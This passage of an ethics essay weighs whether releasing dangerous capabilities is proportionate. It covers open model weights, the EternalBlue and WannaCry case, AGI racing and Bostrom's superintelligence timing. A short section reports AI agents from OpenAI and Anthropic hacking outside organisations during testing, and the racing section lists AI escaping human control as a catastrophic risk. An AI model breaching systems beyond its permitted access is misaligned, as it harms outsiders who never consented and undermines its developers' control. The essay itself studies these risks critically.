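The researchers reported that these results contributed to the decision to publish. So OpenAI took into account what rivals had already released, much as marginal risk analysis allows. It judged the added danger to be small, and did not claim that a great benefit justified a serious danger. The benefits it mentioned were fairly ordinary. Smaller organisations and poorer countries could adapt the models and run them without paying for a closed system. Most of these are pure benefits, which would be weak reasons for accepting many deaths.

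The test was good, but it measured what OpenAI's researchers could make the models do in 2025. If someone finds a better way to train them for attacks in 2030, the published copies will still be available. The harm from an open release can therefore be as distant as the good, so a developer that counts later medical uses has to count later misuse too.

### Harm during testing

AI models can also harm outsiders before their developers release them. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI disclosed the hack, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes. Anadolu Agency reported the same month that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during the company's own evaluations.

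None of these organisations had agreed to take part. Testing does help protect people, since a developer that never tests a model for hacking won't know how well the model can hack before releasing it. But the developers can't use the software company's defence that the harm was unavoidable, because they could have isolated the tests better. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, much as researchers isolate volunteers in a malaria trial. This isolation is worth more to outsiders than an assurance that testing makes the next model safer.

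### When a government keeps the weakness secret

Governments face a related choice when their own experts find a flaw in widely used software. They can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to spy on enemies and criminals. In the United States, a group of agencies decides under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. The charter lists four groups of considerations:

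- *Defence.* How widely do people use the product, how likely are others to discover the flaw, how much damage could they do, and will users install a repair?
- *Intelligence, law enforcement and operations.* How valuable is the flaw against important targets, and could the government get the same results in another way?
- *Commerce.* What would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw became public?
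- *International partnerships.* What would happen to its relations with other countries?

The agencies try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. They start from the charter's presumption that disclosure is usually in the national interest, but the charter sets no ratio between the people a secret flaw might protect and those it might endanger. Its criteria include several questions familiar from proportionality and necessity, such as how likely the harm is and whether a safer means exists.

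The charter includes both near and distant goods. Access to a terrorist's phone may prevent an attack tomorrow, while good relations with an ally may be useful in ten years. All these goods depend on other people's choices. The intelligence benefits are also usually secret, so a citizen whose hospital remains vulnerable cannot check whether the government prevented an attack or only hoped to.

The danger of keeping such a flaw secret became clear six months before the charter appeared. The National Security Agency, an American intelligence agency, had developed a tool called EternalBlue that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, locked people's files and demanded payment. The American and British governments later blamed North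 Korea for the attack.

WannaCry reached about 150 countries. In England, the National Audit Office found that it had disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts, which run the hospitals, and that hospitals had cancelled thousands of appointments. The patients were clearly innocent third parties. The American government had made the tool used in the attack and failed to keep it secret, though it had not released it or wanted anyone to attack a hospital. A state deciding whether to keep such a tool therefore has to count the chance of theft, just as a company deciding on release has to count misuse.

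Microsoft had issued a repair in March, two months before the attack. Many organisations had not installed it, and some were running versions of Windows too old to receive it. In the software case, the directors assume technicians will make the repairs and save 30 people. If a third of those lives depend on hospitals as slow to install repairs as these organisations were, only 20 people are saved. At a ratio of five lives saved for each death, that would justify four deaths instead of six.

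## Does the principle forbid releasing a dangerous capability?

The directors of the invented software company want to publish a tool that criminals will use to kill ten people. None of the four goods they point to passes every test that philosophers have proposed:

| | Kind of good | Causal route | Time | Probability | Shared with those at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Pass | Disputed | Pass | Pass | Partly |
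| Medical research | Disputed | Fail | Pass | Disputed | Hardly |
| Revenue | Fail against deaths | Fail | Pass | Pass | No |
| Averting a later disaster | Disputed | Fail | Pass | Fail | Yes, if it is real |

Only the time column has no failures or disputes, because a life saved in 20 years is still a whole life.

If we judge the goods by their kind, Hurka's view excludes the research and probably the later disaster, while the rule of comparable harms, which fits bystanders better, counts both. If we judge them by how they come about, Hurka would accept only the repairs, and Kamm's principle, read strictly, rules out all four goods. Because Kamm's principle then rules out even this year's repairs, it can't show that distance is the problem.

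The research passes the probability test if we use averages, but not if we ignore small chances. The later disaster fails either way because nobody has an estimate to average. The entries under sharing reflect the fact that poor towns without technicians get nothing from the repairs and little from the research.

Repairs save 30 lives, fewer than the 50 the company needs, so the decision depends on the 100 lives the research is expected to save.

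### Giving the tool to defenders first

Suppose the company can instead give the tool only to hospitals, water plants and laboratories it has vetted, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. Copies occasionally leak, causing one death on average. How much good this limited release does depends on whom the company leaves out.

| Restricted release | Repairs | Research | Deaths | Extra lives saved by full publication, per extra death |
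|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches everyone useful | 30 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Misses some clinics and laboratories | 27 | 80 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Misses most laboratories | 27 | 40 | 1 | 7 |

In the first row, full publication is unnecessary because the company can get the whole benefit without arming the criminals. That would be true even if the treatment saved a billion people. In the second row, publication saves 23 more people and kills nine more, which falls short of five to one. The additional lives saved justify the additional deaths only in the third row, and Kamm's asymmetry might forbid publication even there.

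So a safer route rules out full release outright only when it delivers the same benefits. Otherwise, the directors may count only the extra benefits of full release in its favour. They should also try the restricted release first, because they can add laboratories to the list later but can't take back a published tool. It's fair to object that the company might favour its best customers, but a public body could keep the list instead.

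### If defenders gain more than attackers

Security researchers can argue that publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers in the long run. A repair stops every attacker who would have used the flaw and keeps working, while attackers run out of unrepaired systems. Suppose the repairs save 30 people every year, and the attacks kill ten people in the first year, two in the second and one in the third. The company has saved three people for each death after one year, five after two and almost seven after three.

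This argument depends on distant goods, so anyone who ignores benefits after the first year has to reject it, even though it concerns something as ordinary as hospital software.

The argument that release helps defenders more than attackers also depends on defenders acting. WannaCry spread through hospitals that hadn't installed a patch Microsoft had issued two months earlier. The argument also works only for capabilities that have a quick and easy defence. If a laboratory published a recipe for a new biological virus, a vaccine might take years. Even where defenders do gain more, that is a reason to equip them, and it supports publication only if the company can't find most of them by other means.

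### If somebody else will publish anyway

Companies often say that if they hold back, someone else will go ahead. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) lists this among the likely reasons the leading AI companies carry on despite the dangers they talk about. He quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström replies that explaining behaviour does not excuse it, and compares the companies to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

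But the argument is stronger when it considers what the company's choice changes. Suppose a rival will publish an equivalent tool in a month whatever the company does, and that publishing first adds one month of attacks and one month of repairs. At a steady rate, the extra month causes about 0.8 deaths and saves about 2.5 lives. More than nine tenths of the deaths would have happened anyway.

Directors who subtract the deaths their rival would have caused must also subtract the cures it would have made possible, and those account for nearly all the good. The company's release brings the treatment, if it ever comes, only a month sooner. On the earlier assumption that a year's delay loses five expected lives, that month saves about 0.4 of a life. The company then saves about 3.5 people for each death, compared with 13 in the original case, and fails the five-to-one test.

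That calculation compares the company's act with what the rival will actually do. Mellow (2006), in *Counterfactuals and the proportionality criterion*, argues that judging whether a war is proportionate requires a baseline of what would otherwise happen, but that this baseline must include a moral qualifier. One example is Hurka's comparison with what a state could *permissibly* have done. We could extend the idea to the rival by asking what would happen if it also acted permissibly. If publishing would be wrong for the rival too, the comparison assumes that the rival publishes nothing, and the company must justify all ten deaths.

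Each baseline can give a bad answer. The factual baseline can leave nobody responsible for most of the deaths, as marginal risk analysis does. The moral baseline can require the company to let people die whom it could save. Suppose the rival will publish tomorrow morning without warning, and ten people will die. If the company publishes tonight with instructions for the most urgent repairs, only eight of the same ten will die. Under the moral baseline, eight deaths count against the company if it publishes and none if it stays silent, although everyone at risk would want it to publish.

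The defense seems to depend on whom the rival's wrong would have harmed. The company can cite that wrong if its own release leaves those same people no worse off, but not to people who would have been safe for another month without the early release. An expected wrong can therefore weaken the objection to one's own act, but less often than companies suggest, and only with good evidence that the wrong is coming.

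That evidence is hard to get when everyone is trying to predict what everyone else will do. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, Häggström recalls a newspaper editor who listed the political and commercial obstacles to stopping AI development and concluded that the outcome was already decided. Häggström accepted that the obstacles exist, but objected to calling them insurmountable when nobody had tried to overcome them.

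### Racing a rival state

A government may say that it has to acquire a dangerous capability before a hostile state does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. It has four assumptions:

- Somebody can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it alone could dominate everyone else.
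- A country's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
- Some rival is racing, or is likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly discuss national self-interest. They also describe a moral argument that the United States should race because a democracy is much less likely to misuse such power.

On these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. The first two rows of the table give one country's payoffs as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present them, and only the order of these numbers matters. The last two rows add an invented danger, in which each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5 because it makes a catastrophe more likely.

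| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Hold back, with the danger | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race, with the danger | 2.5 | −1 |

Without the danger, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, but with it, a country should race only if it expects its rival to race. It therefore has a strong reason to find out whether its rival will race and to reassure it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that any opponent is certain to do so, and they point out that a country's own behaviour affects its rival's.

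They also think that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They describe five risks that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- AGI escapes human control.
- Its owners use it to dominate everyone else.
- A frightened rival starts a preventive war.
- Rapid change brings down one institution after another.
- People gradually hand over power to AI until they can't take it back.

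These have different causes, so solving one would not solve the others. If each had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 23%.

Counting only the payoffs to two countries also leaves out people in other countries, who would share the danger without having any say and might gain little from one great power's victory over another.

William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI race*, would allow racing only if there is truly no better way. Saunders worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning. He wants anyone who races to write down in advance when they would stop, keep checking how close the rival is, and seriously attempt diplomacy. He admires the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once it was clear Hitler would not get an atomic bomb. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial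 Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one diplomatic alternative, a halt to progress before AI systems can automate AI research.

Saunders also recounts that when OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, he and several colleagues wanted the company to commit to not releasing models at the two highest levels of risk without first reducing the danger. A senior executive asked Saunders whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to release such a model. OpenAI did make the commitment. The executive's objection has some force, because release could conceivably prevent something worse, and Saunders's own principles leave room for such a case. But the commitment doesn't constrain a company that may make an exception whenever it judges release to be best. An exception is safer if the company defines it beforehand and somebody else decides when it applies.

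The software company can't use the race argument to defend publication. A tool that anyone can download doesn't give one state an advantage over another, because the hostile state can download it too. At most, the argument supports giving the tool to the company's own government.

### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

One version of the argument from later cures has much higher stakes. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch AI that far surpasses human abilities, given that it might kill everyone. He considers only people who are already alive, setting aside the future generations he emphasised in *Astronomical Waste*.

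He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now rather than never lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the risk would have to be below one third. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He answers the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by saying that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

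Waiting may make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Bostrom's basic formula then gives these results:

| Risk if launched today | Best time to wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 9 years | 19% |
| 80% | 14 years | 19% |

At that rate of progress, the best time to launch is always when the risk has fallen to about 19%. After that, another year's delay loses more years of life than the extra safety saves. For 8 billion people, a 19% risk means about 1.5 billion expected deaths.

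Bostrom tries many variations. Giving less weight to later years favours waiting in the basic model, and so does preferring to keep the life one has over gambling on a much longer one. A large improvement in quality of life favours speed. He also expects safety research to advance fastest once there is a finished system to study, so he leans towards reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it fully.

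Nick Bostrom says that no particular policy follows from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A pause might drive AI development into secret or military programmes, require a dangerously powerful system of enforcement, or become permanent. In a preface to the online version, he advises readers not to focus too much on the numbers.

### What Bostrom's critics reject

Some readers will still take the paper as advice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary of it in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it" (Clark, 2026).

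In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks the launch should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that Bostrom's calculation reflects what people want. He suspects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. Many also care about later generations, whom the calculation leaves out.

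In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit used the surgery comparison against Bostrom, arguing that a surgeon asks the patient, whereas Bostrom's calculation in effect lets a planner decide by adding up years of life. Bostrom answered that he does not hold the view behind this calculation all things considered, but that if ethics is complicated, it is worth working out what each part of it implies. Another commenter defended him against the charge that caring only about existing people is selfish, saying that some very altruistic people sincerely hold that view.

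The figures also don't show how the deaths are distributed. Bostrom lets his risk figure stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so his simple model treats a 90% chance of killing everyone the same as the certain death of 90% of people chosen at random. A launch of the second kind would kill 7.2 billion people and give the other 800 million about 1,400 years each. It is plainly a massacre, but *ex ante* contractualists would struggle to object to it because everyone's life expectancy rises from 40 years to 140.

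Bostrom acknowledges that the bargain suits some people better than others. Suppose superintelligence adds 20 years to every life. An 80-year-old with eight years left gains on average if the risk is below 71%, but a ten-year-old with 70 years left gains only if it is below 22%. A launch at 40% risk would therefore help the 80-year-old at the ten-year-old's expense. Bostrom observes that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

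Other commenters asked about safer ways to lengthen life, and Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. If ordinary medical research could add 300 years to the average life, those years would no longer count in favour of superintelligence. The same reasoning applies to giving the tool to vetted laboratories first.

These critics object to the lack of consent, to the people and preferences Bostrom leaves out, and to the neglect of alternatives. They do not argue that a cure's distance makes it worthless. Bostrom also avoids one weakness in the directors' case, because the people he would put at risk are the same people who stand to live longer.

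### How much evidence a release needs

Häggström begins his 2025 paper with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, so the passengers refuse. Häggström thinks OpenAI had an even stronger duty of restraint when it was about to release GPT-5, because it was risking billions of lives and had asked almost none of those people.

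A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström takes that number very seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive, because he distrusts multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms. He relies more on his judgment that the current risk is well into double-digit percentages. The release of GPT-5 without a catastrophe hardly refutes him, since the taxi would probably have landed safely too. But even if AI development as a whole carries a double-digit risk, the risk from any one model may be far smaller.

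Häggström borrows the term *Faust parameter* from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for the largest risk of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. Aaronson would accept up to 2%, because he hopes AI will protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

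He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not demand each person's consent, which would stop any large project. Until such elections are held, he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) likewise argues that whether to build AGI at all is a separate question from how to make it safe, and that being able to build it doesn't justify doing so. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle to AI and concludes that governments would be justified in regulating it even without conclusive evidence of the danger.

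Saunders proposes that nobody should impose significant risks on others without "overwhelming evidence of net benefit", a standard the software company could try to meet. He thinks benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms are too small, but that benefits ten times as large might be enough if the people making the estimates are confident that they aren't off by a factor of ten.

The company would save 130 lives and lose ten, a ratio of 13 to one. But if the chance of a treatment is 0.1% rather than 1%, the ratio falls to four to one. The 1% is a guess, and nobody can rule out a tenfold error in it, so better evidence for that figure would help the directors more than a larger hoped-for cure. Saunders ranks kinds of evidence from mathematical proof down to "vibes", and an informal estimate of a medical breakthrough in 20 years is near the bottom.

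A tenfold margin would block a tool that was certain to save 80 people and kill ten, and the 80 would die. Saunders accepts such losses because he fears wrongly acting more than wrongly holding back when a failure could be unrecoverable. That reason is strong when the failure is human extinction but weaker when it is ten deaths, terrible as they are, so a margin of five to one may be enough for the software company if the evidence is good.

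### Who should make the estimate?

The directors who estimate the chance of a treatment at 1% will also receive the revenue. Saunders wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in such decisions, and independent reviewers to check the case for release. He thinks people who have spent years building something and making it safe can't be relied on to think critically about its dangers, even if they have no money at stake.

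Honest estimates don't remove the conflict, because the releaser may have different stakes from everyone else. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Selfish people who value their own survival should accept even greater risks, because they might gain centuries of life and would lose only their own remaining decades.

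Their values may also differ from the public's. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that a large proportion of people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, and that their beliefs are far from representative. A utilitarian with no shares in the company might still release a tool that most of the people at risk would reject. An independent panel could correct the probability estimates, but what ratio of lives saved to deaths is acceptable is a moral question, and experts have no special authority to answer it for everyone else.

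Competition makes the problem worse because the most optimistic company can release the tool even if all the others hold back. Suppose ten companies hold the same dangerous tool, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of overestimating the tool's benefits enough to publish it. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 65%.

Outsiders can be biased too, because newspapers will name the ten dead if a regulator approves the tool, but nobody will ever identify the patients who died because the regulator refused. A panel should therefore include people who speak for future patients as well as people from the towns at risk. The company's engineers should give evidence, since they know the tool best, but they should not have the final vote.

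### May the company publish?

On the facts as first described, the company may publish. It has no safer alternative, the chance of a treatment really is 1%, and publication saves 13 people for each one it kills. Only exclusion, a heavy discount or a threshold would forbid publication, and none of these is justified well enough to outweigh so many lives.

Real directors could seldom be sure of those facts. They would have only their own estimate to support the 1%, and they could usually find a way to give hospitals and laboratories access first. The company should not publish until an independent panel has confirmed at least a 0.2% chance and the company has tried a restricted release.

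The residents of the poor towns would still have a complaint. The company could answer much of it by spending part of its revenue on technicians for those towns before publication. Although money can't offset a death, this spending could prevent some. If the technicians reduced the expected deaths from ten to six, the 30 lives saved by this year's repairs would meet the five-to-one standard without counting the medical research.
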